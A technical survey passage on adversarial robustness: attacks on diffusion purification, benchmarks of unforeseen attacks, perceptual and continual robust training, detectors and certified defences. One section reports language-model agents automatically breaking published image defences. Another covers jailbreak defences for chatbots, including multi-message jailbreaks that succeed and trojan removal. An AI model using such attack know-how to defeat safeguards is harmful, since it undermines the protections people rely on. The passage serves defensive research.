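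Researchers disagree about how best to attack a randomised defence. The usual method averages the gradient over many random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this can weaken the attack, because the averaged gradient may not work well against any single purification. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. But in the 2026 tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, described below, plain PGD with averaging fooled DiffPure more often than DiffHammer did. Those tests measured transfer to another purifier, so they do not show which attack works better when applied directly.

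#### Attacks outside the original budget

Some of the most dramatic results come from a different threat model. One attack in DiffBreak makes smooth changes over large areas of the image. It limits these changes with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing features from a neural network instead of individual pixels. The attack sets no limit on the change per colour value.

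Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, ran this attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.0%. This is a serious failure if the pictures still look natural, but accuracy was higher at a budget of 8/255, where they list 51.25% under PGD with averaged gradients and 81.40% under BPDA. The 30-point gap shows how far BPDA can overestimate a defence's accuracy, although the two tests used slightly different settings.

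An attack's success also depends on the size of the perceptual limit. When Wang and colleagues gave DiffBreak a tight LPIPS limit, chosen to match the visible change made by their own attack, it fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of ImageNet images instead of all of them.

Their own attack kept its changes to each image within 4/255. It used PGD to compute the changes on a fast purifier with only three denoising steps, then fed the altered images unchanged to other purifiers. These images fooled DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% for ordinary PGD that ignored purification. DiffPure made mistakes on about 5% of the images even without an attack. The attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifier, so this was not a fully black-box test. Still, a full white-box attack on DiffPure should do at least as well as one computed on a substitute.

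| Attack on DiffPure | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the original tests | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% |
| BPDA with averaging | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.40% |
| PGD with averaging | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.25% |
| Transfer from a faster purifier | ImageNet | 4/255 | 36.4% |
| Low-frequency attack from DiffBreak | CIFAR-10 | Perceptual distance only | 0.0% |

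#### A new purifier with a much higher score

Wesego and Rooshenas present TARO as a way to keep diffusion purification viable as a defence. TARO cleans the image through repeated small updates instead of one long denoising run. At each update, the diffusion model denoises the image at two or three noise levels. The high level suppresses the attack but blurs details, and the lower levels restore them. TARO then moves the image towards a combination of the results.

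With two noise levels, TARO reached 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against an attack that used an approximate gradient for the purification process. This would be about 15 points above the record for adversarial training and close to the 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. Accuracy was 71.09% when the team computed the gradient through all of the updates and ran AutoAttack on 128 images.

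A second version also uses a model of adversarial changes, which must be trained on examples of known attacks. Its accuracy was 86.91% under the approximate attack and 87.50% under the full one. These results are only partly reassuring because the full attack was not always stronger. For Score-Opt, an older purifier, the paper lists 64.96% under the approximate attack and 74.22% under the full one. A safer score would count an image as a failure if either attack succeeded.

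Another reason for caution about the high score is that the two-level version without extra stabilisation had 69.21% accuracy under a Euclidean budget of 0.5, well below its 88.27% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks in the same comparison showed the opposite pattern, with about 85% under the Euclidean budget and 65% under the ℓ∞ budget. The two-level version's result is possible because the two budgets allow different changes, but a Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image moves each value by only about 2.3/255. A simple test would be to check the saved images for successful Euclidean attacks that stay within 8/255, since these also count against the ℓ∞ score.

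The team checked one likely source of masking. TARO normally treats the target of each update as fixed, which blocks part of the gradient. Removing this block lowered the score only from 88.27% to 86.51%, so the block explains little of the apparent robustness. All these results come from TARO's inventors, and an outside team may find a better attack. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine earlier defences that, like TARO, adapt at test time.

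### What a thorough test costs

Slow defences are hard to test, so weak ones can keep a high score for longer. One of the attacks by Wesego and Rooshenas took 100 steps and averaged 20 random draws per step, so it had to purify each image 2,000 times and compute a gradient each time. If one purification runs the diffusion model 100 times, the attack needs 200,000 forward passes through that model for one image, plus the backward passes. The team tested 64 images three times.

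The transfer attack of Wang and colleagues needs much less computation, with 40 steps, five draws and three denoising steps per purification. It still took 2.3 minutes per image, compared with 2.2 to 5.0 minutes for the attacks they compared it with. At 2.3 minutes each, their 500 images take about 19 hours, and a test set of 10,000 would take 16 days.

Small samples make the results less precise. If a defence gets 71% of 128 images right, its accuracy over the whole test set could plausibly be from 63% to 79%. This is precise enough to identify a defence whose accuracy falls from 62% to 11%, but not to rank two purifiers that differ by three points. Attacks that need less compute can be run on more images but may miss more adversarial examples per image, so a larger sample does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of robustness.

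### Automating the attacks

Language models might eventually do some of this work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well these models can break published image defences without human help. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defences with public code. They could not get most of them to run after a few hours of effort, often because the code depended on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

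For each defence, the agent (a language model that can run code and edit files) gets the source code, a working version of the classifier, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image. It has to return altered images within that limit. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy by more than half. A careful re-evaluation uses a stricter standard, and the team warns that a success may reflect poor settings in their copy of the defence.

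The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The paper is inconsistent about the second figure, elsewhere giving both 6 and 9 of the 51.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on clean exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

The agents worked in four stages, which shows where they failed. Of the 51 real defences, the Claude 3.7 agent got this far:

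| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful iterative attack | 11 |

The agent never got a gradient from 29 of the defences, and on 20 of those it failed at the first stage. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Masking caused many of the later failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that added up the pixels. When the gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the correct repair.

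The agents' use of the language model cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models might have seen them in training, but giving the models the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve their results.

Scores rose within a few months. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Even a much better agent would need the inventors of a defence to have published code that still runs.

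## Tests on attacks left out of training

Most attempts to break a published defence keep its perturbation budget and search within it more effectively. Real attackers can also switch to a different kind of change. Robustness can fail to generalise in three ways:

- **To new inputs.** A network withstands an attack on its training images but not the same attack on other images. Robust overfitting is the usual example.
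- **To a new algorithm within the same permitted set.** A network withstands PGD at 8/255 but not Square Attack at 8/255. PGD missed adversarial examples that existed all along, so the earlier score was too high.
- **To a new permitted set.** A network withstands changes of up to 8/255 per value but not a small rotation. The earlier score may have been perfectly accurate, because it never covered rotations.

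Researchers test how well a defence handles unknown attacks by leaving an attack out of training and running it on the trained network. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they combine the results of several attacks.

### Average and union accuracy

Suppose that a model correctly classifies 60 of 100 images under attack A, 50 under attack B and 35 whichever attack is used. Its average accuracy is 55%. An attacker who can choose between A and B for each image fails on 35 of them, so accuracy against that attacker is 35%. This is called the union accuracy because the attacker can use any change from the union of the two permitted sets.

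The separate scores do not determine the union accuracy. If 60 of 100 inputs survive one attack and 50 survive the other, anywhere from 10 to 50 could survive both. The union accuracy can never exceed the lowest separate score, and adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both measures and consider the union the more natural one for security.

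### Why robustness to one change can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can be robust to two kinds of change at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One input value, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half. Each of the other d values is weakly related to the label, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. One attacker can change each input value by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ budget), while the other can make any changes whose absolute values sum to at most 2 (an ℓ1 budget).

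A made-up case with 10,000 weak values and η = 0.02 shows the conflict:

- **A classifier that uses only x₀** withstands the ℓ∞ attacker, who can move x₀ by just 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker can spend the whole budget on x₀ and turn +1 into −1.
- **A classifier that adds up the weak values** gets a sum of about +200 or −200, with a random spread of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can change this sum by only 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can move every value by 0.04 and change it by 400.

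Combining the two sources of information does not help. An attacker can flip the sign of x₀ in an input from the class +1, which the ℓ1 budget allows, or raise every weak value by 2η in an input from the class −1, which the ℓ∞ budget allows. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts.

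The team also trained networks on CIFAR-10, because photographs may not behave like this example. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could use either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 changes, a measure called union accuracy. Training on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image raised the union accuracy to 61.1%. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy against them, so a single network with no trade-off could have had a union accuracy of 66.2%, about five points higher than the network trained on both. Training on both attacks also took more computation, because every training image needed one attack of each type.

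The results on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, were worse. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks had only about 50% union accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel changes below a threshold, which is a good defence against ℓ∞ attacks. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD could not find these changes during training. Attacks that don't use gradients did find them, so the network had failed to generalise to new attack algorithms even when the changes were within the limits used in training.

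Even union accuracy can overstate robustness, because an attacker can also combine changes, such as a smaller rotation followed by a weaker ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against both had 65.7% union accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 56.0% against mixtures of the two. On MNIST, the drop was from 83.8% to 62.6%.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues still described the conflict between budgets as one of the two main trade-offs of adversarial training. Some versions of Generalist++ address it by training one copy of the network for each budget and averaging the copies' weights.

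### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

An unforeseen attack is one the defence was not trained or tuned on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of such attacks, and used it to test networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They scored a network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by the best accuracy achieved with adversarial training against that attack, then multiplying by 100.

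Stronger ℓ∞ training helped only up to a point. Raising the training budget from 4 to 16 brightness steps increased the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score on six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Clean accuracy fell by about the same proportion, from 83.9% to 74.5%, which could explain much of that drop. At 32 steps, however, the unforeseen average fell to 31.8, proportionally more than clean accuracy did, so the network seems to have become specialised in ℓ∞ changes.

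A rewritten version by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), also called *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack applies a visible distortion and uses PGD to adjust the distortion's settings instead of the individual pixels:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here A is the distortion, δ is its list of settings and ε limits their size. In the Snow attack, δ sets the brightness of individual flakes. In Elastic, it sets how far each part of the picture moves. Wood overlays wood-grain rings. The main benchmark's score, UA2, is the average accuracy over eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human viewers checked that the images kept their meaning. Defenders may not train on these attacks and must let the attacker compute gradients.

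The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The last column gives the lowest of the eight separate scores, and the union accuracy can't be higher than this.

| Model | Clean images | PGD at 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
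| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is a poor guide to the average when the architectures differ. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image under PGD but has nearly twice the unforeseen average of the ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training. Within one architecture, ℓ∞ training clearly helps, since it raised the ResNet-50's average from 1.6% to 10.0%. Training on ℓ2 attacks helped more, although it gave lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness are correlated overall but distinct. (The paper gives DINOv2's accuracy under PGD as 15.3% in one place and 27.7% in another. The latter is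 exactly its average over the eight attacks, so it is probably a copying error.)

The averages also make the models look more robust than they would be against an attacker who can choose among attacks for each image. ConvNeXt-V2-large correctly classifies 39.1% of images under the Elastic attack but none under the JPEG attack, so its union accuracy is zero. None of these models could have a union accuracy above 14.2%.

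Better ordinary training can also improve the average. ConvNeXt-V2 adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer to the first ConvNeXt, and at 198 million parameters it scores 19.1%, compared with 10.6% for the first version. On CIFAR-10, combining ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%. Generated images also seem to help. Networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks scored about 51% with 50 million generated images, compared with 41.5% and 45.8% without them, though the training budgets differed.

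### Training against a perceptual distance

A defender who cannot list every future attack can train on a much broader set of changes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover all changes that people would barely notice. They measured visibility with LPIPS, the distance that DiffBreak also uses, which compares two images as follows:

1. Run both images through an image network and record the output of each layer.
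2. At every position in a layer, rescale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join all the layers into one long list, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

The attack then looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \|\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big)$$

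The penalty is zero when the images are within a distance ε of each other and grows steadily beyond that. The attack adjusts the weight λ until it finds an image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack on every batch.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting network on five attacks left out of training: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, warping, recolouring and changes to the JPEG encoding. On 100 ImageNet classes, its union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on ℓ∞ attacks. In their study, LPIPS also matched human judgements of how visible a change was.

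The method works partly because the perceptual set contains most of the small changes that the five attacks can make, so fewer attacks count as new. The set does not contain patches, which are plainly visible but don't alter the object. Training also did not make the networks robust within the whole set. The team's strongest perceptual attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy, so a better search within the set can find many failures that the five attacks miss.

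Kaufmann and colleagues later tested perceptual training on their eight attacks, again with 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on an ordinary budget. This is a smaller improvement than one might expect from the original union scores.

The perceptual distance may not even be the reason the method works. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, attribute most of the benefit to the form of the attack, which subtracts a penalty instead of enforcing a fixed budget. They replaced LPIPS with the plain Euclidean length of the change:

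$$\max_{\delta}\ L(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

With a penalty, an image that the network classifies confidently gets a large change, and one that it already gets badly wrong gets almost none. The weight λ follows the same schedule for every image, so the attack needs no search for the right value. With the methods tuned to similar clean accuracy, the reported average accuracy on unseen attacks is 5.9% higher than that of the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100. These averages do not show how the method would do against an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

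### Penalising variation in the outputs

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed variation regularisation in 2022. It keeps ordinary adversarial training but adds a penalty for any two permitted versions of an image that produce very different outputs:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,V(x)} \|s(u)-s(v)\|_2\Big]$$

V(x) is the set of permitted versions of a training image x, u and v are any two of them, and s(u) is the list of class scores the network gives u before converting them to probabilities. These scores can differ greatly between two versions even when the classification loss is small. The penalty discourages such differences, in the hope that an unfamiliar attack will then have less to exploit.

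Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compared it with a simpler penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which measures the largest distance between the scores for a clean image and those for an attacked version. The two penalties are closely related, because if all the attacked scores lie within r of the clean scores, no two of them can be more than 2r apart. ALR also resembles the stability term in TRADES but uses Euclidean distance instead of KL divergence.

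The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The twelve test attacks are the ℓ∞ attack used in training, an ℓ2 attack, warping, recolouring and the eight from ImageNet-UA.

| Added penalty | Clean images | Known attack | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| Variation regularisation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
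| ALR | 83.2% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Change under uniform random noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

The first two penalties lowered clean accuracy by two or three points and did not reduce accuracy on the known attack. Penalising changes under random noise gave the best union accuracy but lowered accuracy on the known attack by more than ten points. Even with this penalty, an attacker who can choose among twelve methods succeeds on more than 91% of images, although the average accuracy is above 50%.

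A theorem by Dai and colleagues limits how much the loss can differ between a known attack and a new one. Apart from a term for sampling error, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the distances that the two attacks can move the scores. The penalties can help because training can shrink the known attack's distance, but they guarantee little because nobody can measure the new attack's distance before that attack exists.

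Adding variation regularisation to perceptual training also raised average accuracy from 26.2% to 29.5% in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes.

### Updating a model when a new attack appears

A defender can also accept that some attacks will succeed at first and aim to repair the model quickly. Dai and colleagues study a setting where the defender tolerates a higher loss for a limited period after a new attack appears. The model must then meet a stricter limit on its loss against the union of all known attacks.

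The tests started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks, then introduced warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring one at a time. Before the network had seen any warping, its accuracy against it was 48.2% with ALR and 2.1% without. ALR left accuracy against ℓ2 attacks at about 70%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4% and lengthened initial training from 8.7 hours to 17.2.

Training a network against a new attack can make it less robust both to old attacks and to ones it has not yet been trained on. After ten passes of training on warped images alone, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the regulariser ALR, it fell only to 62.2%, but the regularised network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, which it had not yet been trained on, fell from 34.0% to 21.4%.

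Continuing to train on old attacks helps. One method uses a single known attack in each batch and more often chooses attacks that still do a lot of damage. The table compares this method, after training on all four attacks, with a network trained from scratch on the most damaging of the four for each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
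| Successive updates with ALR | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| From scratch on all four attacks | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

The updated network has higher average accuracy but lower union accuracy. Its main advantage is speed, because the final update took only 3.4 hours. Without ALR, the same sequence of updates reached 29.4% union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than updating, so the higher average on CIFAR-10 may not hold on other data.

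### Detectors trained on known attacks

A detector tries to reject altered inputs without changing the classifier. Detectors usually learn to recognise attacks from examples, so they may also miss attacks left out of training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to separate clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. They trained small additions to its image and text parts and left the rest unchanged.

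The detector was trained on one of eight attacks at a time and tested on all eight. Most scores were above 90% on macro-F1, which gives clean and attacked images equal weight regardless of how many there are of each. The lowest was 84.4%, for a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method and tested on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide faces from recognition systems. Accuracy in that test was 94.5%, because the two groups were unequal in size and accuracy gives more weight to the larger one.

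This is mainly evidence of generalisation to new algorithms. All eight attacks follow gradients, and several are close variants of PGD. The study did not include rotations, patches or recolouring, so it supports a narrower claim than the word "universal" in its title suggests.

The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its output to the loss and search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector does not flag. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Zhang and colleagues cite that work but report no such attack on their own system.

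### Why a fixed attack is weaker evidence

The designer of a held-out attack doesn't know which defences it will face. The ImageNet-UA attacks use the gradients of the network they are attacking, so they adapt to its weights but not to an unusual defence. If such a defence accidentally masks the gradients, Snow and Elastic can fail for the same reason as PGD, and all eight scores will be too high. An adaptive attacker would notice the failure and change the loss, replace the step that masks them or search without gradients.

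Results also depend on the strength of the attack. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained on ℓ2 attacks against Elastic at several strengths. It looked robust to slight warping, but larger warps showed that its robustness to ℓ2 attacks had not carried over. A benchmark with one fixed strength could miss this, so their score averages results over six strengths.

Publishing a benchmark also makes its attacks less unforeseen. Researchers who never train on the Snow attack can still try several defences and keep the one that scores best against it. Kaufmann and colleagues reduce this problem by offering their other eleven attacks for tuning, but they cannot stop people from choosing defences by their scores on the main eight.

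An adaptive attack within the original budget cannot replace a held-out test because it does not test the defence against changes outside that budget. A more demanding test would let attackers adapt to the defence and choose which kinds of change to make, how large to make them and how to combine them.

### Unforeseen failures in language models

Language models have no natural equivalent of a per-value budget, and people constantly invent new kinds of jailbreak. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, therefore attacked the numbers inside the model instead of its input. If h is the part of the model before a chosen layer and g is the part after it, training solves

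$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Attacking a language model's embeddings is the special case of latent adversarial training in which h, the part of the model before the attacked layer, only converts tokens into numbers. Later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there may have the same effect as many different inputs. The developer does not need an example of an input that causes the failure. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, latent adversarial training usually gave better results than ordinary adversarial training on held-out attacks and clean data. It also helped to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates.

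As with embedding attacks, the limit ε does not correspond to any clear set of prompts. In later tests of several defended chatbots, including one with latent adversarial training, people who spread their attacks over several messages often succeeded where automated single-message attacks had mostly failed.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach closer to continual training. When someone observes a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and the developer uses these to update the defence. The most effective method was to train a separate classifier to block such inputs. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples. The smaller reduction is more relevant when attackers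 change their method after being blocked. The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful jailbreaks, which may already have done harm by then.

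## Certificates that hold for every attack within a bound

A certificate is a proof that covers every change to an input within a stated bound, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing a defence on an attack left out of training, by contrast, shows only how it handles that attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

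In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example of an attack missing a change that fools the network. They ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points on a picture of a handwritten eight, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

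### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier without examining its internal calculations. They start with any base classifier and build a smoothed classifier from it, which gives the answer that the base classifier would give most often if random noise were added to the input. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Certifying one image takes four steps:

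1. Make 100 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Run the base classifier on each copy and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would favour whichever class happened to win there.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the votes. The method allows at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
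4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With noise of 0.5 and a share of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

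The proof considers the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. If the candidate has 90% of the votes at the original image, this classifier has a flat decision boundary 1.28 standard deviations away, at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image 0.32 towards the boundary lowers the candidate's share to 74%, and moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%. A real network may lose votes more slowly, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

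The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If 90 of 100 do, p is only about 0.775 and the radius falls to 0.38. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, p stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for noise of 0.5.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen's team achieved 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 using noise of 0.25, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the best noise level was 1.0, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy. The team trained the base classifiers on noisy images because classifiers trained only on clean images often misclassify noisy ones.

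Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 2080 Ti, or about 42 hours for all 10,000 test images, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit abstention by finding a change just inside the radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but the system often abstains.

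### Why smoothing certifies per-value changes poorly

A radius of 0.64 does not cover the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. To certify that length with noise of 0.5, the candidate would need more than 99.97% of the votes. With noise of 1.0, as large as the whole brightness range, about 96% would be enough, but few pictures remain recognisable with that much noise.

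Dividing a Euclidean radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the input, gives a per-value guarantee. For a radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10, this is about 2.9/255. Smoothing can therefore certify budgets smaller than this, and Carmon and colleagues used it to certify 63.8% accuracy at 2/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius guarantees only about 0.4/255 per value.

Two teams proved in 2020 that changing the type of noise cannot avoid this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers noise drawn independently for each input value from the same symmetric distribution. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the input values. If there are d values and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, while an attacker who shifts every value by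 ε moves the sum by εd. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 28, and shifts of 8/255 move the sum by about 96.

The shape of the noise hardly matters, because a sum of many independent values is nearly Gaussian. For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the theorem shows that no such distribution can certify more than about 5.1/255 for every classifier. Gaussian noise certifies 2.9/255, while uniform noise with the same standard deviation has a limit of about 0.14/255.

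Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allowed noise that is correlated between values. Certifying a fixed per-value budget for every base classifier requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values. They concluded that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √d, is almost the best smoothing can do.

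The constants in their proof are too weak to rule out certifying the standard benchmark. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a gap of 0.8 between the top two vote shares, their bound requires noise of only about 0.03 per value. Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A classifier that averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter but leaves a uniform shift by the attacker unchanged. An image with 16 times as many pixels can then take four times as much noise, which offsets the growth in √d. Higher resolution therefore need not weaken the per-value guarantee, but it doesn't make 8/255 easier to certify.

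Both impossibility results apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier. A method that uses a particular network's weights can do better.

### Sending an interval through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the range of values that each neuron could take under any permitted change. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, it tracks the centre μ of each interval and its half-width r:

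$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| replaces every weight with its absolute value.

The two-value model from the explanation of PGD can be treated as a single neuron with weights of 3 and −4 and an offset of −0.55, where a positive output means "yes". At the input (0.50, 0.20), the output is 0.15. With a budget of 0.03 per value, the output can change by up to 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.21, so it lies between −0.06 and 0.36. PGD reached the lower end, which is negative, so there is no certificate at this budget. With a budget of 0.02, the output lies between 0.01 and 0.29, which proves that the answer stays "yes".

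For one neuron the interval is exact, but it can become too wide in later layers. Suppose two neurons both pass on this score, and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The real output is always 0.1. IBP bounds the two neurons separately, so it allows for one being 0.29 while the other is 0.01. This gives an interval from −0.18 to 0.38, and the certificate fails even though no input could change the answer.

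Training can make the intervals narrower. Gowal and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss, calculated as if the correct class had the lowest score in its interval and every other class had the highest score in its own. They increased the budget gradually from zero because training was unstable otherwise. Calculating the intervals takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

This training lowers accuracy because it penalises the width of the intervals, including the part no real input can reach. The network has to avoid large weights and features that cancel each other, even when they would help it recognise objects. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to tighter bounds making the loss less continuous and therefore harder to minimise, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial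 Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

After training, researchers usually certify the network with a slower, more precise method. A complete verifier, for example, splits the problem into cases by whether each uncertain neuron is on or off. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million cases, so researchers set a time limit, and an image counts as uncertified if the verifier doesn't finish in time.

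### Certified accuracy in 2026

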